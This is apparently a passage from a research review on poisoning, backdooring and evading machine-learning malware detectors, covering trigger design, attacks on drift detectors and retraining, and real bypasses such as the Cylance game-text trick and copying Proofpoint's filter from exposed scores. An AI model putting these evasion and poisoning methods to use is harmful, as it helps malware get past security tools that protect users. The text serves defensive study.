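The attack remained strong when Tian and colleagues designed it on separate data and used only features they could change in real files. Under these constraints, 30 planted Windows programs cut detection to 0.018%, and 100 planted Android apps cut it to 0.045%. In a sandbox, 169 of 200 modified Windows programs kept their original behaviour. But the Windows attack worked relatively poorly when they designed it on a neural network and used it against boosted trees, even with thousands of planted files.

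They tried eight defences against the attacks with 30 programs and 100 apps, and five were ineffective, including the isolation forest. The other three gave mixed results:

- MNTD, which inspects finished models for signs of a backdoor, classified 83.7% of the Windows models correctly but only 52.6% of the Android ones, hardly better than guessing.
- Training with added noise, so that no single file has much influence, restored Windows detection to 100% but cut accuracy on ordinary files to 86.0%.
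- An autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct normal files, restored Android detection to between 29% and 92%, depending on the trigger, and failed on Windows.

To remove the gaps, Tian and colleagues compress the features by clipping extreme values and merging rare ones with their neighbours. Small numbers of planted files then had no effect on the Windows network, but about 2,000 still cut detection to roughly 41%. The false positive rate rose from 0.48% to 0.74%, or about 2,600 more false alarms on 999,000 benign files. The autoencoder also worked on the compressed features, restoring detection to 95.1%. Compression alone helped only modestly on Android.

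### Protecting one family, or one file

Most attackers don't need a backdoor that admits any malware. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that malware authors gain nothing from protecting their competitors, and a narrower backdoor should be harder to find. Suppose a detector flags files that score above 0, and the attacker's malware scores 1 while other malware scores 2. A trigger that lowers every score by 1.5 brings the attacker's files to −0.5, so they pass, but other malware only drops to 0.5 and is still flagged. A neural network can also learn to respond to the trigger only when it occurs together with traits of the attacker's malware family.

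To find such a trigger $m$, Yang and colleagues minimise

$$\lambda_1 \ell_{\text{own}} + \lambda_2 \ell_{\text{others}} + \lambda_3 \ell_{\text{benign}} + \lambda_4 \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first loss is small when the detector lets the attacker's triggered malware through, the second when it still catches other triggered malware, and the third when it still classifies triggered benign files as benign. The last term keeps the trigger small, and the $\lambda$ values set how much weight each term gets. The best trigger and the poisoned detector depend on each other, so the method improves each in turn, which approximates the two-level poisoning problem.

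The backdoor was tested on a neural network trained on Android apps from 2015 and 2016, with about 100 poisoned apps making up 0.1% of the training data. Across ten malware families, 74% to 98% of the attacker's malware carrying the trigger evaded detection. Other malware with the same trigger evaded detection in 9% to 66% of cases, so the backdoor was not always very selective. It was least selective for families that closely resembled the rest of the malware. When the defender already had two thirds of the chosen family's files, correctly labelled and without the trigger, the attack still succeeded 88% to nearly 100% of the time in three families.

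When the triggers were made from pieces of code that real apps can carry, the attack succeeded between 79% and 93% of the time in the same three families. The software for this extends the Android tool by Pierazzi and colleagues. When Scano and colleagues tested the published version of that tool, it produced apps that crashed.

Yang and colleagues also tested four defences, including MNTD. In MNTD, the defender trains thousands of practice detectors, half of them with random backdoors, and then trains another model to tell the two halves apart. The AUC measures how well this works, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. MNTD's AUC was 0.919 against Severi and colleagues' inconspicuous attack at a 4% poisoning rate, but never exceeded 0.57 against Jigsaw Puzzle at rates of 0.1% to 0.2%.

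The two results are hard to compare directly because the first attack targeted Windows files and used at least 20 times the poisoning rate. A fairer comparison uses only the Android data, where MNTD scored 0.960 against an ordinary backdoor, though the researchers had given it a rough indication of which features to examine. STRIP, which mixes a suspect file with others and checks whether the verdict stays unusually stable, dropped from 0.80 on the ordinary backdoor to below 0.49 on Jigsaw Puzzle. Activation clustering, which looks for unusual groups in a network's internal responses, and Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, also failed.

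The narrowest backdoor hides a single malicious file from the detector. In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, Shapira, Berend and colleagues (2020) add a trigger to the benign files that most resemble one chosen malicious program, then to the program itself. In 23,400 trials on EMBER, reducing detection of the chosen program to 0% took an average of 7.5% poisoning for a neural network and 8.7% for boosted trees. Reducing it to 50% took about half as much. Accuracy on other files fell by less than one percentage point.

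Hiding one program this way takes a great deal of effort. Shapira and colleagues estimate that a real attack would take a few million files. They think a large botnet could submit that many, but a campaign of that size would give the vendor many chances to notice it. To defend against backdoors that let a whole malware family through, they retest a few samples of each family after every retraining. This caught up to 99.23% of family attacks but performed poorly against attacks that hide a single file, because the rest of the family still tests normally. They thought it was more promising to check for files unlike the training data, but they had not fully developed that check.

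### Backdoors inside a network that reads raw bytes

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker knows the detector's feature list. A network such as MalConv has no such list because it learns its features from the bytes. In *Lookin’ Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors*, D’Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues first tried adding a fixed byte sequence to benign training files. This failed on MalConv. Even when 30% of the training data carried the sequence, at most 8.5% of the malware containing it passed, compared with about 4% of the test malware after an update on clean data. A second network, AvastNet, let up to 39.4% through when 5% of the training data was poisoned.

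A likely reason is MalConv's pooling step, which keeps only the strongest response to each learned feature anywhere in the file. If a byte sequence produces only weak responses, pooling discards them, and the later layers have nothing to associate with the label. When the researchers put the sequence into malware falsely labelled benign, about 90% of malware containing it passed as benign at 30% poisoning. The network could therefore learn the sequence when the rest of the file contradicted the label, much as the toy detector learns more from an office tool than from a word processor.

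The successful attack puts the trigger in latent space, the numbers the network computes internally. It raises a few of these numbers above their usual levels in both malicious and benign files, so that pooling does not discard them. Different bytes can produce the same internal values, so the planted files need not share any visible byte sequence.

An attacker who knew the whole model got all 4,000 triggered test files past MalConv with 0.1% poisoning. An attacker who knew only the model's design and a fifth of its original training data got 38% of them through with 3% poisoning. With the design but none of the data, the attacker got 32% through with 9% poisoning. These poisoning rates are hard to interpret because D'Onghia and colleagues describe 0.1% as 32 files in 32,000 but 9% as 45,000 files, when the update set held only about 64,000. The results with partial knowledge may therefore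 require much heavier poisoning of the update than the percentages suggest.

Neither STRIP nor MNTD reliably detected the latent backdoor. STRIP partially separated clean files from triggered ones, and the researchers think adapted versions of both methods might work.

### Why some attempts fail

Other attempts have been far less successful. One unreviewed report of 420 experiments found success rates mostly below 4%, and fixed byte sequences failed against MalConv in a peer-reviewed study. But Tian and colleagues reproduced Severi and colleagues' triggers in another peer-reviewed study and found them stronger than first reported. With a strong trigger of 16 features and 300 carefully chosen files, they reduced detection to 1.2% on their neural network. Severi and colleagues had needed 3,000 randomly chosen files to reduce it to 21.0% on theirs.

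That reproduction did not test the best-known figure, 2.8%, which was for boosted trees. It also showed that the inconspicuous trigger works partly as an evasion attack, because its features are signs that a file is harmless. On a neural network trained without planted files, adding a 16-feature trigger of this kind cut detection to 19.3%.

An attempt to replicate a strong backdoor attack could fail if the trigger or the planted files are poorly chosen. If many genuine files share the trigger, they weaken the planted files' effect on what the detector learns about it. Planted files that are already plainly benign also barely change what the detector learns. Someone who chooses both the trigger and the files at random could plant thousands of files with little effect.

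Whether a backdoor works also depends on the type of model. A tree detector responds to a feature only if at least one of its splits uses it. The boosted trees in Severi and colleagues' experiments had 100 trees with up to 31 end points each, which allows at most 3,000 splits for 2,351 features. SHAP values computed on those trees identify features the trees use, whereas a trigger designed on a neural network may change features they don't use. This would explain why Tian and colleagues' attack transferred poorly, but it doesn't make boosted trees safe from an attacker who can query them.

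Feature hashing can spoil a trigger before training begins. Suppose an attacker adds the same piece of text to two programs, and it falls into a bucket that already holds 37 items in one and 112 in the other. The totals become 38 and 113, so the programs still have different values for that bucket. Drebin lists its features individually, which lets an attacker invent new ones, but before training, developers often drop features that contribute little. When Tian and colleagues planted invented features and then made such a selection, only some of those features remained. A vendor could remove part of a backdoor this way without knowing it was there.

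These studies date from 2020 to 2023, and the researchers attacked their own models, trained on files from 2020 or earlier. The May 2026 experiment by Košťál and Jureček gives some newer support for the mechanism, if their detector did learn to treat the alteration tools' traces as harmless. But their planted files were malware falsely labelled benign, so the result does not confirm that correctly labelled, harmless files could do the same to a 2026 detector.

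## Does retraining on new samples close the gaps or open new ones?

A vendor that never retrained its detector would be safe from any backdoor planted after the first training run, but the detector would get worse over time because malware and harmless software both change. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) traces concept drift in malware mainly to changes within existing families, such as new functions, new obfuscation and adaptations to other environments. New families also appear. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) used Windows malware collected in 2024, in which between 27% and 50% of each month's families were new since the month before.

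Drift hurts a detector when a feature no longer indicates the class it indicated in training. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) measures drift by checking which features keep their link to malware or harmless software in the next batch of files. Publisher details would fail this check once malware authors copied them, as in the earlier example.

### Testing on files from the future

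Researchers can easily miss this decay if they split their files into training and test sets at random. If a malware family of 100 files first appears in October, a real detector trained in September would have seen none of them. But a random split that puts 80% of all files into training would train the detector on about 80 of them and test it on the other 20.

In *TESSERACT* (2018), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues argued that this mistake, which they called temporal bias, had inflated published results on Android malware, where $F_1$ scores reached 0.99. They also described spatial bias, which arises when the test set contains an unrealistic share of malware. A detector that catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of benign files has an $F_1$ score of 0.94 if half the test files are malware, but 0.87 if a tenth are. They proposed rules for choosing test files and tried them on three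 Android detectors and 129,000 apps from about three years. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

*AsmRAG* (2026) tested a detector built on EMBER features against files from after its training period. Its $F_1$ score fell steadily from 0.948 on files from June to September 2023 to 0.905 on files from June to December 2024. If missed malware and false alarms were equally common, the share of malware missed rose from 5.2% to 9.5%. The Android detectors that McFadden and colleagues trained decayed much faster.

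### The retraining loop

The simplest schedule is to retrain the detector at fixed intervals. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compares this with retraining only when the incoming files have changed. Its best method draws a boundary around most of the files and tracks the ratio of files outside it to files inside. If 50 of 1,000 files fall outside one month and 200 the next, the ratio rises from about 0.05 to 0.25, and the vendor retrains. In 400 experiments, retraining when a change was detected was nearly as accurate as retraining on a schedule and took far fewer training runs.

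A vendor also has to choose which new files to label, because analysts can study only a few of them. The usual loop has four steps:

1. The malware detector judges the new files, and a drift detector, which is a separate model, ranks them by how unfamiliar they are.
2. Analysts label the most unfamiliar files, sometimes after running them in a sandbox.
3. The vendor adds these files to the training set and either trains a new detector from scratch or continues training the old one.
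4. The vendor ships the updated detector, and the loop starts again.

Choosing unfamiliar files makes good use of the analysts' time, but it also helps an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor. A good trigger is rare, so files that carry it are likely to look unfamiliar. In the earlier counting example, 90 planted files made up 0.9% of the training set. If analysts label the 500 most unfamiliar files in a feed of 10,000 and all 90 are among them, the planted files make up 18% of the new training material. The analysts correctly label them benign, which does not stop the attack. Choosing 500 files at random would include only about four or five of the 90, but the analysts would spend most of their time on files already familiar to the detector.

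Some researchers reduce analysts' work by letting the detector label new files itself. This is dangerous because malware that already evades the detector then enters the next training set labelled as benign. *ADAPT* (2025), which uses this kind of labelling, acknowledges that it has not solved the problem of targeted poisoning.

An attacker can also target drift detection. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes two such attacks on data streams in general. The attacker can fake drift to force an unnecessary update, or add poisoned data during real drift to slow the model's adaptation to it.

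Regular retraining gives attackers repeated chances to poison the detector. If an attacker makes one attempt per monthly update and each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but a real attacker might learn from failures or keep failing for the same reason. *Trident* (2026) cites research which found that malware authors often test early versions of their malware by submitting them to public detection tools. However, each submission also gives defenders a sample.

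### Getting past the drift detector as well

In this loop, malware that the detector calls benign can still end up in front of an analyst. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, therefore count an attack as successful only if the file passes both models:

$$\text{success}(x) = \mathbb{1}\big[\text{verdict}(x) = \text{benign}\big] \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\text{drift}(x) < \text{drift}(s_k)\big]$$

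Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $s_k$ is the last file within the analysts' budget of $k$ files.

CADE, one of the two drift detectors tested, uses an autoencoder to describe each file by a few numbers, then measures how far the file lies from the centre of each class. If benign files typically lie at a distance of 2 from their centre, a file at 2.2 looks familiar and one at 9 doesn't. CADE selects the file at 9 if it is also unusually far from the malware centre.

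Transcendent scores each file using the p-values described earlier, which give the share of a class that looks at least as unusual as the file. It multiplies the p-value for the predicted class by 1 minus the p-value for the other class. A file with p-values of 0.6 for benign and 0.05 for malicious scores 0.57, so it looks familiar. A file with 0.02 for benign and 0.01 for malicious scores about 0.02, so Transcendent sends it to the analysts.

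The attacker in the study knows a tenth of the vendor's training data and trains surrogate models on it. In the Windows experiment, the attacker can only increase 17 of the 2,381 features. Against the malware detector alone, bigger changes evaded detection more often. With the surrogate that imitated that detector, evasion rose from 77.7% for the smallest changes to 100% for the largest.

When attacks had to evade both the malware detector and CADE, they could succeed less often as already large changes to the malware grew. The altered malware had feature values unlike anything in the training data, so CADE placed it far from the benign centre. Transcendent was easier to evade with large changes because it measures distance from the boundary between the classes. A file with very unusual feature values can be far from that boundary on the benign side and still look typical.

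The backdoor attack produced a similar conflict. With only 100 planted files, all the triggered Windows malware passed the malware detector, but adding more could lower the success rate against both models at once. According to the researchers, this is because the autoencoder must also reconstruct every file from the few numbers that represent it. It has to spread the planted files out to keep them distinguishable, and there isn't enough room near the benign centre.

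The paper's measurements only partly support this explanation. In one Windows test with a small autoencoder, the average distance of triggered malware from the benign centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of planted files went from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, the distance fell from 0.63 to 0.59.

The paper gives the combined success rates only as graphs, and the experiments changed lists of features rather than working programs. The analysts could also inspect a generous share of the Windows files, 500 of 6,212, or 8%. At that rate, a vendor with a million new files a month would need to inspect 80,000. Inspecting a smaller share makes the drift detector easier to evade. Even so, a drift detector gives the vendor a second chance to catch disguised malware, and *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) cites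 earlier research in which one unexpectedly did so.

### Telling a backdoor from drift

A drift detector finds unfamiliar files but doesn't show whether they are new or planted. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) propose a test for this in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*. They start with a malware detector that already has a backdoor and try to distinguish malware carrying the trigger from files that are merely unfamiliar. Despite the title, they don't attack the retraining itself.

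The test replaces some of a file's features with values from other files, many times over, and measures how much the average score changes:

$$\text{change} = \left|\frac{\bar{s}_{\text{noisy}} - s_{\text{original}}}{s_{\text{original}}}\right| \times 100\%$$

Noise should change the score of triggered malware a lot, because it sometimes destroys the trigger. In the toy detector, malware that scores 2 drops to −0.9 when it carries a trigger with a weight of −2.9. If noise removes the trigger half the time, the average score rises from −0.9 to 0.55, a change of 161%. A word processor that scores −3.5 and loses its familiar text half the time averages −2.75, a change of 21%.

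In one experiment on network traffic, triggered files changed by about 225%, files from a program missing from the training data by about 150%, and other clean files by 25% to 75%. The researchers also ran the test on 152,188 Android apps from 2015 and 2016. Their detectors were at least 98% accurate on ordinary test files but hardly better than guessing on malware families missing from the training data. Triggered malware again changed most, followed by the unfamiliar families. CADE couldn't separate these two groups. The researchers call their results preliminary and report no detection rate or false positive rate for the Android test.

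The toy detector also suggests a gap in this defence. Suppose the attacker puts the trigger into a word processor for the next round of poisoning. The file scores −6.4, and if noise removes the trigger half the time, its average score is −4.95. That 23% change is about the same as for an ordinary word processor, so the test may well miss harmless files that plant a backdoor, even though it can catch malware that uses one. Before the first successful poisoning, the detector has no backdoor for the noise to disturb.

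### Hardening a detector that keeps adapting

Li and colleagues studied evasion rather than poisoning. Their target, AdvDA, is a detector designed to adapt to drift with few new labels. It turns each Windows program into an image and trains a neural network to minimise

$$L_{\text{old}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_2\, \Omega$$

The first two terms are the losses on older and newer labelled files. The third, $\Omega$, grows when another model can use the network's internal values to tell old files from new ones. Reducing it encourages the network to rely on traits that old and new malware share. The researchers retrained AdvDA five times, once a month, on the old files and 500 randomly chosen new ones, and each time tested it on the following month's malware.

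The white-box attack directly makes small changes to all the pixels of the image, but nobody showed that the changed images correspond to working programs. The black-box attack, MalGuise, has access only to the detector's score. It alters the order in which a real program's code runs, in ways designed to preserve what the program does.

The researchers hardened AdvDA by training it on altered malware. The table gives attack success rates and the share of unaltered malware caught, averaged over the five months and over false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

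| Changes used for hardening | Strong white-box attack | Black-box attack | Unaltered malware caught | Training time per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| Weak white-box | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| Strong white-box | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | about 0.9 hours |
| Black-box, new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| Black-box, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

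Hardening against one attack did not reliably protect against the other, and protection carried over poorly between strengths of the same attack. The detector hardened on weak white-box changes let through 3.2% of malware when the changes were equally weak, but 75.9% when they were four times as large.

The low black-box attack success rate against the undefended detector is probably due more to the detector's design than to its monthly updates. MalGuise succeeded over 90% of the time against MalConv on the same malware. Li and colleagues suggest that AdvDA's image network responds mainly to a file's overall structure, so small local changes have little effect.

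Ordinary misses were a bigger problem than the black-box attack, MalGuise. AdvDA missed about 30 in 100 unaltered malicious files. If MalGuise got 12.9% of the other 70 past the detector, it would add about nine misses. Hardening on new malware would cut those nine to about four but would not reduce the 30. These figures are rough because the researchers attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught, which was probably the easiest to recognise.

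### Made-up samples for a new campaign

When a campaign is new, a vendor may have only a handful of files to retrain on. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, adds synthetic examples. The method creates no programs, only the internal numbers that a detector would compute for them:

$$\tilde{m} = g + \alpha\Delta$$

Here $g$ describes a benign file, and $\Delta$ is the direction from selected benign files towards the new malware family. The factor $\alpha$, between 0.1 and 1, sets how far to move $g$ in that direction. The result counts as malware, although no such file exists. The vendor retrains only the detector's last layer on it.

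Rullo simulated 57 campaigns with malware from 2019 and 2020. In each one, MalConv was trained on five files from the target family and a large collection of other malware, then tested on the family's next ten files. It detected 510 of the 570 test files. For the 23 families in which it missed at least one file, Rullo retrained it with 50 synthetic examples per family. This raised the total detected to 558, and the detection rate in those 23 families from 74% to 95%.

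However, the false positive rate rose from below 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. On 999,000 benign files, 8% would be about 80,000 false alarms. A vendor could also catch more malware by lowering the cut-off, and Rullo doesn't compare the two detectors at the same false positive rate, which would show whether his method does better than that. One of his checks suggests that much of the gain isn't specific to the family, because the correct family's direction $\Delta$ did better than an unrelated family's in only 14 of the 23 cases.

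The experiment therefore shows that synthetic examples can make a detector more likely to flag some malware, but not that they improve detection at a false positive rate a vendor would accept. The method could also be sensitive to poisoning, which Rullo didn't test. If one of five real files is mislabelled, it contributes a fifth of the average that determines $\Delta$.

### When retraining favours the defender

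Retraining can remove a backdoor as well as install one. In the counting example, 95 benign and five malicious files carried the trigger, so its weight was −2.9 and malware that scored 2 could pass. Suppose the vendor then catches $m$ malicious files with the trigger by other means, such as watching what programs do when they run. If it labels them correctly and trains on them, the weight becomes

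$$w = \ln\frac{5 + m}{95}$$

With eight such files, the weight is −1.99 and the malware scores just above 0 again, so retraining has repaired the detector. But if the labels come from the detector itself, it labels all eight files benign, and the weight falls to $\ln(5/103) \approx -3.0$, which strengthens the backdoor.

Retraining therefore works best against large campaigns, if the vendor has labels that don't depend on the detector. An attacker who sends malware to thousands of computers will probably supply the eight files fairly soon, but one who uses the trigger on a single target may never do so. The vendor can't rely on its drift detector to find these files, because the planted files may have made the trigger look familiar.

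The effect of retraining also depends on how long the vendor keeps new files. AdvDA discards each month's new files at the next update, so an attacker would have to plant the trigger again every month. But the vendor would also lose the eight files that exposed the trigger. The vendor could avoid this by keeping confirmed malware and letting unvetted benign files expire, though this might cause more false alarms on new kinds of harmless software.

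McFadden and colleagues found that updating a detector on ordinary files weakens its hardening, so the hardening has to be renewed too. For AdvDA, making altered versions of the new malware and training on them took about 46 minutes per update on the researchers' equipment. A vendor could therefore repeat the process monthly, but would still have to guess which attack to prepare for.

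## What has been shown against security products in use, and what have real attackers done?

Researchers ran most of the experiments described so far on detectors they had trained themselves. Commercial products are harder to study because vendors keep their training data private, and criminals rarely explain their methods. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists many of the published cases in *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, last updated in July 2026. It calls a case an "exercise" if somebody attacked a system to test it, and an "incident" if the event was not a planned test.

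MITRE invites outsiders to propose cases, so an entry may be a submitted report that MITRE has not checked. The cases labelled "incidents" also include one in which a security researcher, rather than a criminal, got into a facial recognition company's files.

### A game that Cylance's detector trusted

The best-documented case is a July 2019 exercise against CylancePROTECT, a product from BlackBerry's subsidiary Cylance that used a neural network to judge Windows programs before they ran. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains how two researchers from the small Australian security company got malware past the product using text copied from a video game.

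Cylance installed the trained network on its customers' computers, so the researchers could study it on their own copy. They read the product's logs, Cylance's patents and finally the model itself. This gave them almost everything a white-box attacker would want except the training data. They found that the network described each file by 7,000 features and gave it a score from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most benign. (The toy detector's scores run the other way.)

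A second mechanism could override that score. It compared the file with a few dozen stored profiles of known programs, and if the file was close enough to one of them, that profile determined the verdict. Such a list of exceptions is called a whitelist when it lets files through. One of the profiles was named after a popular online game.

The researchers couldn't use the exception directly, because malware would have had to match the game on thousands of features. But they guessed that Cylance might have wrongly flagged the game, made an exception for it, and later retrained the network to classify it correctly. If so, the network might have learned to treat the game's text as a sign that a file was safe, wherever that text appeared. They bought the game, copied text out of its main program and added it to a well-known password-stealing tool without changing the tool's code, which raised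 the tool's score from −852 to +999.

The researchers changed one byte of the tool before taking the first score, and Cylance still flagged it, so the new fingerprint can't explain the later jump in score. Many later tests of commercial products lack this control. The researchers also ran modified programs on machines protected by Cylance, and none were blocked.

Next, the researchers tried the ten most common kinds of malware in May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security, and all ten got past the detector. They then downloaded and tested 384 malicious files. Security Affairs' *BlackBerry Cylance addresses AI-based antivirus engine bypass* reports that over 83% of these got past it. When the researchers added the text several times, the rate rose to 88.54%, or 340 files.

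Repetition can help an attacker if the detector counts how often something occurs. In the toy detector, familiar text has a weight of −1.5. If that weight applied each time such text was added, malware that scores 2 would drop to 0.5 after one addition, which the detector still flags, and to −1 after two, which it doesn't.

The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, gives different figures in its public warning *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). It puts the reported success rate at about 85% and says Cylance's own tests gave 50%. Chance would move an 88% rate measured on 384 files by only about three percentage points either way, so Cylance must have used different files or a different procedure. CERT doesn't describe Cylance's files or procedure, but points out that an attacker would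 need little effort at either rate.

### Where did the preference come from?

The network had learned a shortcut, but published accounts disagree about how. MITRE attributes the bypass to the second mechanism overriding the first. Skylight Cyber's researchers, who developed the bypass, considered that route but abandoned it. By their account, the network itself was biased, and they used the exception only to choose which game to try.

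In September 2019 the researchers added that text from many other games worked just as well. Unless Cylance had made exceptions for all of those games, the researchers' explanation, an exception followed by retraining, is also incomplete. A simpler possibility is that the benign training files included a lot of commercial software, including games, and the network learned to associate its text with harmless files. Deciding between the two explanations would require Cylance's training data, which the researchers never had.

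Either way, the result supports the laboratory findings on shortcuts with evidence from a commercial product. It doesn't show how common such preferences are. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, notes that the researchers hadn't tried the method on any other vendor's product. He also criticises them for publishing before warning Cylance, which left customers exposed until the vendor had a fix.

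### Was the bypass universal, and did the patch work?

Cylance had a fix within three days. On 21 July, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the flaw but denied that it was a "universal bypass". It said the technique let attackers get past "one of the anti-malware components" in certain circumstances.

Skylight Cyber and Cylance used the word "universal" differently. Skylight Cyber meant that the same text worked on nearly any malicious file, whereas earlier tricks had to be fitted to one program at a time. In that sense the claim is a little too strong, since 44 of the 384 files were still flagged after repeated additions. Cylance meant that its product had other layers, such as controls on scripts and on what programs do in memory. That is true, but those layers didn't block the modified programs that Skylight Cyber ran. Skylight Cyber doesn't specify which of them were switched on.

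Cylance's patch added checks for tampering to the feature-extraction software, changed the model to detect when some features carry too much weight in a verdict, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In the toy detector, the second change might be a rule that familiar text can lower a score by at most 1.5, however often it appears. The malware above would then stay at 0.5, but adding a different sign of harmlessness, such as publisher details, would still lower its score to −0.5.

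CERT had much the same worry. It expected the patch to stop the published text from working and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough room to evade detection. CERT based this on experience with image recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would restrict attackers more than images do. Later laboratory attacks using Windows and Android malware have mostly supported its guess, though several of them broke some of the programs they changed.

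On 7 September 2019, Skylight Cyber reported that the method still worked on Cylance's home edition. Cylance had told Skylight that it had fixed the business edition, which Skylight couldn't test. Later that month, BlackBerry Cylance announced in *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) that the testing company SE Labs had modified widespread malware with the original technique and some others, and that the updated business edition had caught every variation.

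SE Labs is independent, but it ran the test at Cylance's request, and the announcement doesn't give the number of files or the false positive rate. If the patched product still missed one modified file in ten, it would have had a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of catching every file in a 10-file test, but would almost certainly have missed at least one in a 100-file test. The false positive rate matters because a vendor can always catch more malware by flagging more files, including harmless ones. The test is decent evidence that the published trick stopped working on the business edition, but not much evidence about how the product would handle a new one.

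None of these accounts describes a criminal using the method, though anyone could have, because the researchers eventually published their material and applying it took no skill.

### Copying an email filter from its scores

Cylance's attackers could inspect the model because it was on their own computer. In a second case from 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security attacked a model they couldn't inspect, the one behind Proofpoint's email filter. It detects spam, not malware, but it faces the same problem because strangers write the emails it classifies.

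Proofpoint's filter wrote its scores into the hidden header of each email it processed. According to MITRE, researchers sent many emails through the system, collected the scores and trained a neural network to predict them from the words in each message. They used this surrogate model to find which words raised or lowered the score, then used those words to write malicious emails that the real filter rated as safer.

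An attacker could copy the toy detector exactly from five scores, one for the bias and one for each weight. A real filter takes account of many thousands of words, and they interact, so the researchers needed many emails and got only an approximate copy. The copy was good enough because an attacker only has to know which words help.

NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the flaw's entry in the US government's catalogue of software vulnerabilities, confirms that outsiders could build a copy from the exposed scores and use it to write emails that score better. It lists versions up to 8 September 2019 as affected and links to two advisories from Proofpoint. Neither NIST nor MITRE gives a success rate, so these records don't show how many of the researchers' test emails got through. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity as low, at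 3.7 out of 10.

The exposed scores were a mistake in the product's design and had nothing to do with how Proofpoint trained its model. Hiding them would make copying the model slower but wouldn't stop certain words from improving an email's score. An attacker could still learn about those words by seeing which emails are delivered.

### Vendors and contestants as attackers

Some vendors attack their own detectors. MITRE's catalogue includes a test by Kaspersky's machine-learning team on the company's own product, which extracts features on the customer's computer and sends them to a detector in the cloud. The team worked out the features from the software on the computer, labelled a collection of files with the product's verdicts, and trained a surrogate on them. They then altered malware to fool the surrogate, and in most cases it also got past the real detector. The catalogue gives no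 exact figure, but Kaspersky had little reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own product.

Palo Alto Networks, another security company, ran two exercises on models that look for malware in network traffic. The first targeted the detection of messages that malware exchanges with its operators. The researchers built a stand-in for their production model and trained it on similar data. The stand-in caught about 99% of malicious traffic with a false positive rate of around 0.01%, but after the researchers altered the messages, it classified them as benign with over 80% confidence. The second exercise targeted the detection of throwaway web addresses generated by networks of infected computers. A publicly available detector had caught more than 70% of the addresses from 16 such networks, and a small change to each address reduced the detection rate to below 25% for every network. Both exercises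 were closer to laboratory experiments than the catalogue's list of targets suggests, because one tested a stand-in and the other a publicly available detector.

Public contests fall between laboratory studies and attacks on products in use. Endgame's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, announced in 2019, gave contestants 50 malicious Windows programs and full access to three detectors trained on the EMBER data. Contestants had to alter the programs so that as many as possible got past the detectors, while keeping each program's original function. That requirement makes a contest better evidence than a study that changes only lists of features. Contestants also have no interest in making a particular method look good, unlike the designer of an attack.

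Endgame stressed that the three detectors were not products. They had no lists of known files, and the organisers had set the cut-offs so that the detectors initially caught all 50 programs. As a result, the two neural networks wrongly flagged more than half of all benign files. The third detector, made of decision trees, wrongly flagged fewer than 5 in 1,000.

The two networks are still useful targets because their low cut-off makes the attacker's job harder. An altered program has to look more harmless than half of all harmless software. A vendor who can't tolerate false alarms would set the cut-off much higher, and many programs that failed in the contest would then evade detection. A contest can't measure the effect of everything else in a product, such as cloud checks and monitoring of running programs.

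Endgame also observed that real attackers more often change a program's source code, or the way they compile it, than edit the finished file. Researchers mostly edit finished files because they usually don't have the source code. Malware writers do have it, and can rebuild the program as often as necessary without the risk of breaking it.

The newest product tests are the 2026 VirusTotal experiments. Dautartas et al. and Scano et al. each roughly halved the number of engines that flagged their files, while most of the leading products that Košťál and Jureček tried resisted altered malware well. Unlike the Cylance figures, these results are current, but they can't show what any engine had learned.

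### Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

The case that MITRE files as a poisoning incident by a real attacker also took place on VirusTotal. Around 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had submitted many samples of it to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples all had the same compile time and equivalent text, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers concluded that someone had run one ransomware file through a tool that automatically rewrites code.

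Many of the resulting files didn't work, but several antivirus vendors still labelled them as the same ransomware family. According to MITRE, this "poisoned the dataset" that machine-learning models use to recognise that family.

The evidence for the uploads is reasonable, though it comes from a single team's report. The evidence for poisoning is much weaker. MITRE lists the attacker as unknown and gives no references. The entry dates from December 2020, when *added VirusTotal case-study* (keithmanville, 2020) credited it to Christiaan Beek of McAfee and already included the claim about the data set. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), in another database of AI failures, repeats MITRE's description almost word for word, so it adds no independent support.

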